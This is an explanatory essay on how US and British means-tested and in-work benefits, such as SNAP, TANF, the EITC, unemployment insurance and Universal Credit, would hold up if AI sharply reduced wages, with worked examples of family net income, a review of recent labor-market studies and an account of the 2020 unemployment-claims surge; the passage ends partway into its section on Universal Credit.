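# How means-tested welfare systems break down when labor income disappears

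## How benefits are tied to wages, and what losing the wages would mean

A means test limits a benefit to people whose income, and sometimes savings, fall below a set level. Food aid, housing help and public health insurance for the poor commonly work this way. Most governments also run programs that insure workers against losing a job or top up low pay. Nearly all of these programs are based on the assumption that working-age adults usually earn a wage, and that those who don't will soon earn one again.

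In rich countries the assumption has mostly held since the Second World War, except in deep recessions and in certain regions that lost their main industry. Some economists and heads of AI companies now think it could fail for a large group of workers, because AI may come to do much of the work that employers pay people to do. The effect on a welfare system would then depend on details that make little difference in ordinary times, such as whether a payment is available to people with no earnings or starts only with the first dollar earned, how fast it shrinks as earnings rise, and whose budget it comes out of.

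### Four kinds of benefit

Means-tested benefits pay the most to the poorest people. Under SNAP, the US food aid program often still called food stamps, a household with no income gets the maximum for its size, and the amount falls as income rises. The range of earnings over which a benefit shrinks is called its phase-out, or taper in Britain.

In-work benefits go only to people with earnings. The US Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is also means-tested, because it has an income limit, but it pays nothing to a person with no earnings. The credit grows with each dollar earned over a phase-in range, levels off, and then phases out.

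Workers earn contributory benefits through past wages or payroll contributions. US unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers part of their former wage for a limited number of weeks. It is funded mostly by payroll taxes on employers, and people who have never held a job do not qualify for it.

Universal benefits go to everyone in some broad group, whatever they earn. Alaska pays a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly every resident, children included.

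Some means-tested benefits have a work requirement, so they end unless the recipient works, trains or volunteers for a set number of hours or proves an exemption. This makes them partly like in-work benefits.

### Why governments look at earnings

The simplest reason to means-test a benefit is that a payment that stops at a modest income goes to a fraction of the population, so the same budget gives each recipient more. In a debate that Semafor published in April 2026, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute put the cost of paying every American $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. That is the gross cost, and a government that paid everyone could take back much of the money by taxing better-off people, though it would have to raise tax rates to do so.

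Governments also want people to take jobs, and a payment that is largest at zero earnings reduces the gain from taking one. Economists worry that payments can discourage work even without a means test. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they expected a universal basic income to lower labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, by 2 percentage points. They did not expect a substantial drop from any of the other five policies in the survey.

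Fairness also matters to many voters, who think that people who can work should, and that people who paid in have earned their benefits. In the same survey, more of the public supported a job guarantee (57.1 percent) than a universal basic income (47.9 percent). That fits this view, though people may want a guaranteed job for other reasons. Among economists, more supported the basic income (37.4 percent) than the job guarantee (13.7 percent).

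The arguments from incentives and fairness depend on work being available. If employers aren't hiring, keeping payments to jobless people low will push few of them into jobs, and passing a test of willingness to work will depend largely on luck. But the cost argument gets stronger when wages disappear, because claims rise as tax revenue from wages falls.

### Net income and the participation tax rate

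A little notation makes the trade-offs exact. A person's net income at earnings y is

N(y) = y − T(y) + B(y)

where T(y) is the tax due on those earnings and B(y) is the benefit payable at that level. The participation tax rate is the share of earnings that a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits by taking a job instead of having none:

participation tax rate = 1 − [N(y) − N(0)] / y

At a rate of zero, the worker keeps the whole wage on top of the income they would have without a job, and at 100 percent the job adds nothing to that income.

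A hypothetical benefit pays $800 a month to an adult with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so it runs out at $1,600 of monthly earnings. There is also a flat 10 percent tax on earnings. Without a job, the adult has a net income of $800. With a job that pays $1,000 a month, the adult pays $100 in tax and receives a $300 benefit, for a net income of 1,000 − 100 + 300 = $1,200. Earning $1,000 raises net income by $400, so the participation tax rate is 60 percent. The rate is 60 percent throughout the phase-out because it is the sum of the 50 percent taper and the 10 percent tax. Above $1,600 it declines because there is no benefit left to lose, and at $2,000 it is 50 percent.

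If that benefit is replaced with an invented in-work credit of 40 cents per dollar on the first $1,000 of earnings, net income without a job is zero. At $1,000 of earnings it is 1,000 − 100 + 400 = $1,300, and the participation tax rate is minus 30 percent, meaning that the government adds to the wage. The credit creates a strong incentive to work, but it gives nothing to a person who cannot find a job.

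A universal payment can produce the same net incomes as the means-tested benefit. Suppose the government gives everyone $800 and taxes the first $1,600 of earnings at 60 percent and the rest at 10 percent. Every worker ends up with the same money as before. A negative income tax, which pays most to people with no income and withdraws the payment gradually as income rises, can be set to give the same result. The administrative difference is that workers who lose their jobs are already receiving the universal payment, but they get the means-tested benefit only after they apply and prove that the income is gone.

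### Three ways to lose a wage

*Economic Policy Framework*, by the AI developer Anthropic (2026), distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labor market settles again, from a lasting restructuring in which demand for human labor stays much lower. It adds that people may keep their jobs while their pay and job security erode. Each of these three scenarios strains a different part of the benefit rules.

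Unemployment insurance is meant for temporary spells without wages. The worker has a recent wage record, needs part of the wage replaced for some months, and then goes back to work. Its weak point is speed, because an office with staff and software for normal times may receive years' worth of claims in a few weeks. Means-tested benefits can be a poor substitute if they turn away people with savings.

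In permanent joblessness, unemployment insurance runs out, and the worker can't build the new work record needed to claim it again. In-work credits pay nothing while the worker has no job. The worker is left with B(0), the amount a means-tested or universal benefit pays at zero earnings, and can lose even that if the benefit has a work requirement. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by entrenching the link between income and employment.

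The phase-out becomes important when jobs remain but pay far less. Suppose a worker used to earn $3,200 a month, or $2,880 after the 10 percent tax, and can now find only a job that pays $800. In the table, the invented benefit for a person with no earnings stays at $800, and only the taper changes.

| Benefit withdrawn per dollar earned | Net income with no job | Net income earning $800 | Participation tax rate at $800 | Earnings at which the benefit ends |
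|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $800 | $1,320 | 35% | $3,200 |
| 50 cents | $800 | $1,120 | 60% | $1,600 |
| 80 cents | $800 | $880 | 90% | $1,000 |

A person with no job gets $800 in every row, so the taper makes no difference to someone permanently out of work. For a worker earning $800 a month, the choice of taper changes monthly income by up to $440. With the steepest taper, that worker is only $80 a month better off than without the job, and commuting costs could easily use that up. A worker whose pay has halved to $1,600 gets no benefit under the two steeper tapers.

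The gentle taper avoids most of this, but it extends eligibility up to $3,200, so a general fall in wages would bring many more people into the program at once. No design provides a decent floor, a low participation tax rate and a low program cost at the same time.

In-work credits can make a fall in pay worse. Under the hypothetical credit, when a worker's earnings drop from $1,000 to $500, the credit drops from $400 to $200. Net income falls from $1,300 to $650, a loss of $650 compared with $500 in lost wages.

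When a worker first loses a job, nobody can be sure whether the loss is temporary or permanent, and the two kinds of loss may come in sequence. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) comments on the dispute between people who regard AI as a normal technology and people who expect it to displace workers wholesale. It treats the two forecasts as stages of one transition, in which particular groups first lose their jobs but have others to move to, and the economy needs much less human labor only later. If so, officials would apply rules for temporary unemployment to the early losses and might be slow to notice when those rules no longer fit.

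### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States does not have mass unemployment. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs where analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year, which can lower the unemployment rate because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the labor force is really shrinking yet. Berger notes that unemployment is at its lowest since January 2025 and that 80.7 percent of people of prime working age have a job.

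Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an average hour of work buys a little less than it did a year earlier. We can't tell from the monthly figures whether AI contributed to this.

The clearest signs of an AI effect concern young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and found a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. In the August 2026 revision, with data through June 2026, they report a relative decline of 19 percent. They find no comparable decline among experienced workers and no displacement across the economy as a whole. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more of them or cutting base pay.

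The paper calls these early, descriptive indicators and does not claim to show cause. The pattern is weaker with controls for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In France, too, hiring has changed before total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study of October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, while firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as before.

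Other studies have found less evidence that AI is affecting employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs, compared with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The results held when they counted graduates who want a job but aren't searching, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

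An unemployment rate can miss graduates who settle for worse jobs, though. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they move into lower-paying sectors. This may be why earnings can fall while base pay in the ADP records stays steady, since employers have not cut pay for a given job but fewer graduates get it.

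If that reading is right, the losses so far fall on the people unemployment insurance covers least. A graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job and has little or no wage record, so they usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. A graduate who takes lower-paid work isn't unemployed. Anthropic's framework proposes monthly payments for new entrants who cannot find work after a documented search, but it groups these payments with its responses to unemployment of around 10 percent.

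Experts' expectations for the coming years range from barely noticeable change to upheaval. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, falls from 60 to 45 percent. The 69 economists in a Forecasting Research Institute survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, gave very rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14 percent. In that case, the median economist expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, with AI responsible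 for about half of the long-run drop, or some 10 million jobs. The 80 percent interval for 2050 runs from 45.5 to 61 percent. According to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would advance. Company heads differ too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, while Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected more people to have lost their jobs to AI by now.

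People could also lose their jobs if AI disappoints investors. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) summarizes a survey in which macroeconomists saw little risk of recession soon, but named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next one. Such a recession would probably look like an ordinary temporary shock, at least at first.

People disagree about whether any of this justifies new programs now. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued in Semafor for direct payments as an "insurance policy" that would start automatically on economic triggers. Bourne replied that mass unemployment remains speculative and that people will shift to other work as machines take over particular tasks. Bourne may well be right, but existing benefits will be the first response to any large loss of wages. There is already plenty of evidence on how they work in that situation, because coalfields,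 factory towns and whole countries have lost wages on a large scale for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Five questions about any benefit

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it gets gradually worse under strain instead of failing outright. A benefit degrades gracefully if it keeps reaching people on time and in useful amounts as wages fall and claims rise. Five questions test whether a benefit would do this.

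1. Who is reached? Eligibility rules settle only part of this. Take-up, the share of eligible people who actually receive a benefit, can be low where the administrative burden is high, meaning the work of learning the rules and proving eligibility, along with the stress and stigma of claiming.
2. How much do they get? For a jobless person the figure to look at is B(0), and for someone on reduced pay it is B(y) at the new wage. Either one means little until set beside the net income the person had before.
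3. How fast does the money come? Some programs are automatic stabilizers, whose spending rises by itself when incomes fall. Others need a new law first, and even an automatic program can be slow if the claims office cannot keep up.
4. For how long? A time limit that suits a six-month job search can leave a permanently jobless person with nothing. Frequent renewals and work requirements can end a benefit early even where the law sets no limit.
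5. Who pays? Payroll taxes shrink along with payrolls. A block grant, a fixed sum that a state or region receives for a program whatever the number of people in need, leaves the local government to find the extra money or to ration what it has.

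## A US family's benefits as its earnings fall to zero

In the United States, B(0), the income that benefits provide to a person with no earnings, depends mainly on whether the person has children and which state they live in. One example is a single parent with two young children whose earnings fall from $40,000 a year to $20,000, then $10,000, then zero. Four programs supply most of this family's cash and food aid: the EITC, the child tax credit, SNAP, and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the cash welfare program that states run with a federal block grant. The EITC and the child tax credit require earnings, while SNAP and TANF pay the most to families with none.

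### The two tax credits

The amounts for 2026 are in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), the tax agency's yearly list of inflation adjustments. For a single parent with two children and earnings of y dollars, the EITC is

- 0.40 × y, for earnings up to $18,290
- $7,316, for earnings between $18,290 and $23,890
- $7,316 − 0.2106 × (y − $23,890), for earnings above that, until the credit reaches zero at $58,629.

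The child tax credit is worth up to $2,200 per child. It first cancels any income tax the family owes. The IRS then refunds the rest, up to $1,700 per child or 15 percent of earnings above $2,500, whichever is less. At $40,000 the parent owes $1,585 in federal income tax, which the credit cancels, and the IRS refunds the remaining $2,815 of the credit. At $20,000 the parent owes no income tax, because the first $24,150 is tax-free, and the refund is 0.15 × (20,000 − 2,500) = $2,625.

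At $10,000 of earnings, both credits are still phasing in, so they shrink as earnings fall. The EITC is $4,000, and the child credit is 15% of earnings above $2,500, or $1,125. Both are zero at zero earnings. Congress removed the child credit's phase-in for 2021 only.

### Food aid and cash welfare in two states

SNAP starts from a maximum and subtracts 30 percent of the household's net income:

monthly SNAP = maximum − 0.30 × (0.80 × earnings + other cash income − deductions)

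According to USDA's *SNAP* (2026), the maximum SNAP benefit for three people has been $808 a month since October 2026, and the standard deduction from monthly income is $217. Households with high housing costs can deduct up to $769 more. The formula counts only 80 percent of earnings and reduces the benefit by 30 cents for each dollar counted, so the benefit falls by 24 cents for each extra dollar earned.

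TANF payments vary much more from state to state. The National Center for Children in Poverty (NCCP, 2026) lists maximum monthly payments for a family of three ranging from $204 in Arkansas to $1,430 in Minnesota, with a median of $583. Minnesota's figure probably includes food aid, since CBPP (2024), a policy research group, put the state's cash benefit at $686 in July 2023. New Hampshire, at $1,329, is therefore a better example of a high-paying state. Mississippi pays $260, the second-lowest amount.

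The two states also treat earnings differently. According to NCCP's *TANF State Profile Summary 2025/2026* (2026) for Mississippi, the state deducts $90 a month from earnings and, for six months once in a lifetime, ignores earnings altogether. After those six months, a parent earning $833 a month has $743 of counted income, nearly three times the maximum grant, so the table below shows no payment. New Hampshire calculates a grant by subtracting counted income from its maximum, as New Hampshire DHHS's *613 Grant Determination (FAM)* (2022) explains. NCCP reports that this calculation counts only half of earnings.

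The table's amounts are in dollars per year and use the current SNAP rates for all twelve months. They assume the family has no other income, few savings, and housing costs too low to qualify for the extra SNAP deduction. They exclude state income taxes and include only the employee's share of payroll tax, 7.65 percent.

| Yearly earnings | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
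| Payroll tax | −3,060 | −1,530 | −765 | 0 |
| EITC | 3,923 | 7,316 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Child tax credit refund | 2,815 | 2,625 | 1,125 | 0 |
| SNAP, Mississippi | 0 | 5,676 | 8,076 | 9,540 |
| TANF, Mississippi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,120 |
| **Net income, Mississippi** | **43,678** | **34,087** | **22,436** | **12,660** |
| SNAP, New Hampshire | 876 | 5,676 | 4,788 | 5,688 |
| TANF, New Hampshire | 0 | 0 | 10,944 | 15,948 |
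| **Net income, New Hampshire** | **44,554** | **34,087** | **30,092** | **21,636** |

At the bottom of the table, the New Hampshire family receives less food aid than the Mississippi family because SNAP counts TANF as income. Each extra dollar of TANF reduces SNAP benefits by about 30 cents.

In Mississippi, when the family's earnings fall from $40,000 to $20,000, it ends up $9,591 worse off, because benefits and lower taxes make up more than half of the lost wages. The fall from $20,000 to $10,000 costs it $11,651, more than the wages it loses, and the fall from $10,000 to zero costs it $9,776. The family's total benefits are highest, at $15,617, when it earns $20,000. When it earns nothing, they are $12,660, less than at $10,000 or $20,000. In New Hampshire, benefits keep rising as earnings fall and reach $21,636 at zero.

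New Hampshire's higher floor weakens the incentive to work. For a job that pays $20,000, the participation tax rate is about 38 percent in New Hampshire and minus 7 percent in Mississippi, so the Mississippi parent gains more than the whole wage by working. New Hampshire's rules also create a cliff at about this level of earnings. The eligibility test deducts only 20 percent of earnings, which leaves the family with $1,333 of monthly income, about $4 over the $1,329 limit. If it earned $100 less a year, it would qualify for a grant of about $500 a month. The limit may soon rise, since the state statute, New Hampshire General Court's *Adjustment of TANF Financial Assistance* (2017), ties the maximum payment to 60 percent of the poverty guideline, or about $1,366 on the 2026 figures.

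### How much of the loss SNAP replaces

The zero-earnings column overstates what most poor families in Mississippi receive, because few of them get TANF. NCCP counts 3 participating families for every 100 families with children in poverty there, compared with 22 in New Hampshire. A Mississippi family with no earnings and no TANF gets $808 a month in SNAP and nothing else from these four programs.

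When that family loses its last $10,000 of earnings, it loses $9,235 in take-home pay and $5,125 in tax credits, a total of $14,360. Its SNAP benefit rises from $673 to $808 a month, an increase of $1,620 over the year. That increase equals just under a third of the lost credits and 11 percent of the total loss.

Many renters would get back even less. SNAP lets a household deduct the part of its housing costs that exceeds half its income after other deductions. At $10,000 of earnings, a parent who pays at least about $675 a month for rent and utilities has no net income under SNAP's rules and already gets the full $808. When this parent loses the job, SNAP doesn't rise. The family's income drops from $24,056 to $9,696, a loss of $1.44 for each dollar of lost wages.

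The credits work much better when a parent is out of work only briefly. If the parent loses the $40,000 job at midyear, annual earnings are $20,000 and the EITC rises from $3,923 to $7,316, though unemployment benefits above $3,890 would start to reduce it. The refund usually arrives early the next year. The credit disappears only after a full calendar year without earnings, so a parent who lost a job in June 2026 and never found another would get a larger refund in 2027 and none in 2028.

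### An adult without children

A single adult with no children qualifies for less aid, and so has less of it to lose as earnings fall. The EITC for this group is at most $664, about the payroll tax a worker pays on $8,680 of earnings, and ends when earnings reach $19,540. TANF requires a child in the home. Net income after federal taxes is $34,320 at earnings of $40,000, $18,380 at $20,000, and $11,951 at $10,000. With no earnings, it is $3,672, all from SNAP ($306 a month).

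Even that figure assumes the payments last all year. Most childless adults can get SNAP for only three months in any three years unless they work or train for about 80 hours a month or qualify for an exemption. Someone who can't meet the requirement gets a total of $918 over three years. Some states and counties run small general assistance programs, but in much of the country B(0) for this adult is close to zero.

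### Health insurance below the poverty line

Many workers lose their health insurance when they lose a job. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created two replacements. It expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty line, and it subsidized private plans bought on public marketplaces. Congress limited the subsidies to people with incomes at or above the poverty line because it expected Medicaid to cover everyone below it. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse the expansion, and Mississippi is one of those that did.

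The result is another benefit that can disappear as income falls. Under the 2026 guidelines, which apply to marketplace coverage in 2027, the poverty line is just under $16,000 for one person and about $27,300 for a family of three. A single adult in Mississippi who earns $20,000 can get a subsidy, but if the same adult expects to earn $10,000, they get neither a subsidy nor Medicaid. The parent in the example can get a subsidy at $40,000 but not at $20,000. At zero earnings the parent will probably qualify for Medicaid, because states without the expansion still cover parents with very low incomes. The children have public coverage throughout. A childless adult with no earnings usually gets neither Medicaid nor a subsidy. In New Hampshire, which expanded Medicaid, both the parent and the childless adult can move onto Medicaid, subject to new rules on reporting work hours.

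The gap may not open immediately. Unemployment benefits count as income for the subsidies, so a laid-off worker can stay above the poverty line until the benefits run out. A worker whose income drops below the line partway through the year can also generally keep that year's subsidy if the marketplace accepted a higher estimate at enrollment, but faces the gap at the next enrollment.

Underestimating the year's income has become riskier. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the July 2025 budget law, removed the cap on how much of an excess subsidy lower-income households must repay, starting with tax year 2026. A jobless person who expects a low income for the year and then finds a well-paid job must now repay all of the excess.

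### Savings limits

A laid-off worker can have no income and still fail a means test because of money in the bank. SNAP's federal asset limit is $3,000, or $4,750 for a household with a disabled member or someone aged 60 or over. A worker with $10,000 in savings who spends $2,500 a month would wait nearly three months to qualify. Retirement accounts don't count toward the limit.

States can lift the SNAP limit through an option called broad-based categorical eligibility, which makes a household eligible for SNAP if it qualifies for a minor TANF-funded service. USDA lists 46 states and territories that use it. New Hampshire has no savings limit and an income limit of 200 percent of the poverty line, and Nebraska has a savings limit of $25,000, according to FRAC, an anti-hunger group. Mississippi stopped using the option in July 2019 (Associated Press, 2019). The table is based on the assumption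 that the federal limits still apply there, so it shows the Mississippi family getting no SNAP at $40,000.

Mississippi's TANF asset limit is $2,000, excluding a home and a car, according to the state Department of Human Services' *TANF* page. New Hampshire allows applicants $1,000 but lets families already on the program keep up to $5,000, so someone who has just lost a job faces a stricter test than someone who has been on assistance for a year. NCCP lists limits of $1,000 in Texas and $10,000 in Nevada, while Colorado has dropped the test.

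Unemployment insurance, the child tax credit, marketplace subsidies and Medicaid for most working-age adults have no savings limit. Neither does the EITC, but a person with more than $12,200 of investment income cannot claim it. Earning that much at a 4 percent return would take about $305,000 in savings. So savings limits apply mainly in SNAP and TANF, the two programs that pay cash or food aid to people with no earnings.

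### What happened to the EITC in past downturns

The schedule shows what a family would receive at each level of earnings, but not how many families move to each level when jobs become scarce. Bitler, Hoynes and Kuka (2017) examined that question in *Do In-Work Tax Credits Serve as a Safety Net?*, using about 104,000 federal tax returns a year from 1996 to 2008. They chose those years because Congress barely changed the EITC schedule in that period.

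Their method compares states whose unemployment rates rose at different times and by different amounts. They grouped the returns by state, year, marital status and number of children, and estimated

EITC claims per potential filer = β × state unemployment rate + state effect + year effect + family-type effect + error

The state effects control for lasting differences between states, such as Mississippi and New Hampshire, and the year effects control for anything that affected the whole country at once. β therefore measures whether claims rose more in states where unemployment rose more. A positive β means that the credit acts as an automatic stabilizer.

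Among married couples with children, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment increased the share claiming the credit by 6.1 percent and the dollars paid per potential filer by 5.7 percent. Among single parents, it reduced claims by an estimated 1.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly minus 4 to plus 2 percent. That rules out a rise as large as the one for married couples, though it doesn't establish that single parents as a group lost credits in downturns. Single parents are the main recipients of the credit. In 2008 they made 59 percent of claims and received 74 percent of the money.

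Most of the difference comes from the second earner. Suppose a married couple with two children earns $40,000 from one job and $30,000 from the other in 2026. Their combined earnings are above the $65,899 limit for couples, so they get no EITC. If they lose the $40,000 job, they get the full $7,316 credit, which replaces 18 percent of the lost wage. A single parent who loses a $30,000 job also loses a credit of about $6,029.

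In 2006, about three-quarters of married filers with children earned too much for the EITC, so a fall in earnings could bring them into its range. Only 29 percent of single filers with one child, and 18 percent of those with two or more, earned too much. For the rest, a fall in earnings could increase, reduce or eliminate the credit.

Two further results support this explanation. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, the number of single parents filing a tax return fell by 1.6 percent, which would happen if some no longer had earnings to report. This estimate is only marginally significant. In separate survey data, eligibility for the credit did rise among single parents with some college education, by 3.2 percent. They tend to earn more, so a bad year is more likely to leave them with moderate earnings than with none.

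Even at its most responsive, the EITC responded less than the programs for people out of work. The same one-point rise in unemployment increased the number of people on unemployment insurance, relative to state population, by 14.5 percent, on food stamps by 8.4 percent, on TANF by 7.7 percent and on the EITC by 2.3 percent. Bitler and colleagues note that spending has shifted toward the EITC, from about equal to TANF-type cash welfare in 1994 to more than seven times as much by 2012.

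The study doesn't conclude that Congress should redesign the credit, since insuring people against job loss was never its stated purpose and it has raised employment and reduced poverty. That conclusion is reasonable for a period when unemployment averaged 5 percent, but the study provides little evidence about a lasting loss of jobs. The protection for married couples depends on one spouse still having work. If jobs disappeared in both spouses' occupations, the couple would be in the same position as the single parent.

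### When an in-work credit is better than a negative income tax

There is a serious argument for giving larger benefits to low-wage workers than to people without jobs. In the standard version, from a 2002 paper, Emmanuel Saez weighs the value of helping low-paid workers against the cost, including the cost of any change in how much people work.

Start with a system that pays the same amount to a jobless person and to a low-paid worker. Now add one dollar to each low-paid worker's payment. Let g be the social value of that dollar compared with a dollar of government revenue. Some jobless people will take jobs because work has become slightly more attractive. Their move costs the government almost nothing, since it was already paying them the same amount out of work. The change is therefore worthwhile if

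g > 1

When this condition holds, the best system gives low earners more than it gives the jobless, as an in-work credit does. The result also requires people to respond mainly by deciding whether to work, rather than how much. If many better-paid workers cut their hours to collect the credit, its cost rises and a negative income tax looks better.

Saez's model assumes that everyone who looks for a job finds one. *Optimal Income Taxation with Unemployment and Wage Responses* (Kroft, Kucko and colleagues, working paper 2016, published 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, a credit leads more people to look for work, which can reduce everyone else's chance of finding a job. Wages may also change. As a result, a dollar of credit can be worth less than a dollar to low-paid workers as a group.

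To measure the difference, they compare two participation elasticities. Each gives the percentage rise in the number of people working or looking for work when the financial gain from a job rises by 1 percent. The micro elasticity holds wages and the chance of finding a job constant. The macro elasticity lets both adjust across the whole labor market. People decide whether to look for work according to what they expect to gain from it, so if the macro response is smaller, competition for jobs or lower wages must have eaten up part of the gain. In a simplified version of the model, in which taxes in one part of the labor market do not affect the others, the condition for an in-work credit becomes

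g > micro elasticity / macro elasticity

Kroft and colleagues estimated both elasticities for single women in the United States. They got a micro elasticity of 0.63 from expansions of the federal EITC, which affected women with and without children differently, and a macro elasticity of 0.51 from changes in state credits and welfare benefits. Dividing the micro elasticity by the macro elasticity gives a threshold of about 1.24. If society values a dollar for low-paid workers at $1.10 of revenue, an in-work credit is justified under Saez's condition but not under the revised one.

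The threshold also appears to rise when unemployment is high. Both responses seem to shrink and the ratio between them seems to grow, which would move the best policy closer to a negative income tax. This evidence is weak because the estimates by level of unemployment are imprecise.

The argument might also apply to a permanent loss of jobs. If the micro elasticity stayed at 0.63 while scarce jobs pushed the macro elasticity down to 0.21, g would have to exceed 3 to justify paying the jobless less than the low-paid. As the macro elasticity approached zero, no plausible value of g would be high enough. The logic seems right to me as far as it goes, but the numbers are invented, and nobody has observed such a labor market.

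The elasticities come only from single women in ordinary US labor markets, where most job seekers eventually found work. The calculation is also of little use for a world in which people keep their jobs at much lower pay. Under the current rules, a parent whose earnings have dropped to $10,000 still collects $5,125 in credits. A negative income tax that replaced those credits would have to pay at least as much at that level of earnings, or the family would be worse off.

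## Unemployment insurance and Universal Credit in the spring of 2020

Most laid-off Americans would turn to unemployment insurance before SNAP or TANF, because it has no savings limit and does not count a spouse's income. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic closed workplaces, and weekly applications for unemployment insurance reached nearly ten times the previous record. Britain responded to the same shock with Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit that does not depend on past earnings.

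### From payroll tax to weekly payment

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance program under federal rules. The state first checks an applicant's earnings over a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim filed in late March 2020, that meant wages from October 2018 to September 2019. Someone who started a first job in October 2019 therefore had no countable earnings after almost six months of work, although many states would then check a more recent period. The state also asks why the job ended, and it usually rejects people who quit or were fired for misconduct. Self-employed and gig workers rarely qualify because no employer has paid unemployment tax for them.

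The weekly benefit is a share of past wages (the replacement rate), often about half, up to a maximum set by each state. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that most states pay for up to 26 weeks, while Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Florida's maximum is $275 a week, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. A Florida worker who had earned $3,200 a month would get at most $3,300 in total, about one month's pay. A federal-state program called Extended Benefits adds 13 to 20 weeks where unemployment is high, but its triggers work so badly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times.

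Employers pay for regular unemployment benefits through a state payroll tax, which goes into the state's trust fund. An employer's tax rate rises after it lays people off. Some states tax only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly wages, so an employer with a 3 percent rate pays $210 a year per worker. Paying one person $400 a week for 26 weeks costs $10,400, about what the tax on 50 such workers raises in a year. A state therefore has to build up its fund in good years. If the fund runs out, the state borrows from the federal government, and employers face higher taxes later.

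A separate federal payroll tax pays for the claims offices. States get more of this money when they have more claims to process, so in 2019, when unemployment was very low, they had little to spend on staff and software.

### Six million claims in a week

Weekly applications for unemployment insurance rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million, according to Evermore (2026) in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. Evermore, of the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, writes that nearly every state's computer system crashed under the load in April.

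The Labor Department expects states to make at least 87 percent of first payments within two or three weeks, depending on the state. By June 2020 they were making only a little over half on time. That figure leaves out applicants who were still waiting to be paid.

Congress knew that the regular program would miss many people and pay the rest too little. In late March it created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and others who could not get regular benefits, added weeks of benefits for people who had used up theirs, and gave every recipient another $600 a week. The $600 was flat because many state computer systems could not calculate a higher percentage of each worker's wage. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could collect more than their former pay, with a median replacement rate of 145 percent.

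The money for the self-employed was slow to arrive. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 38 days after the law passed to make their first payments under the new program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that most states at first paid these claimants only the minimum, not an amount based on their earnings. But the programs eventually reached 53 million people and paid out $850 billion, according to Evermore, which argues that they helped keep the recession short.

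Pandemic Unemployment Assistance initially relied on applicants' own statements about their work, and organized groups used stolen identities to file claims in bulk. In 2023, GAO estimated that fraud across all the unemployment programs totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of what they paid out. Some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block false claims.

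Honest claimants had trouble too. Several states had asked people only once whether COVID-19 was the reason they were out of work. In the fall the Labor Department told states they needed a reason for every week, so states asked claimants to account for the past months. Anyone who didn't reply, even if they never got the notice, owed money back.

Each deadline in Congress caused further disruption. The $600 supplement ended in July. President Trump replaced it in August with a smaller payment, but fewer than half the states had set up the new payment when the money for it ran out on September 5. Congress extended the other emergency programs at the end of December, just before they lapsed, but payments still paused while states reprogrammed their systems.

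The federal government paid for the emergency programs, but regular benefits drained the states' trust funds. More than twenty states borrowed, and their combined debt passed $50 billion in 2021. California alone owed about $20 billion and has paid back little of it. Empty funds can weaken the program for years. Equitable Growth notes that after the 2007–2009 recession, many states lowered their replacement rates because they were short of money.

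### Universal Credit

Universal Credit replaced six older British benefits for people of working age, in and out of work. It pays a standard allowance plus amounts for rent, children and some health conditions. In outline, the monthly payment is

Universal Credit = allowance and additions − taper × take-home earnings − deduction for savings

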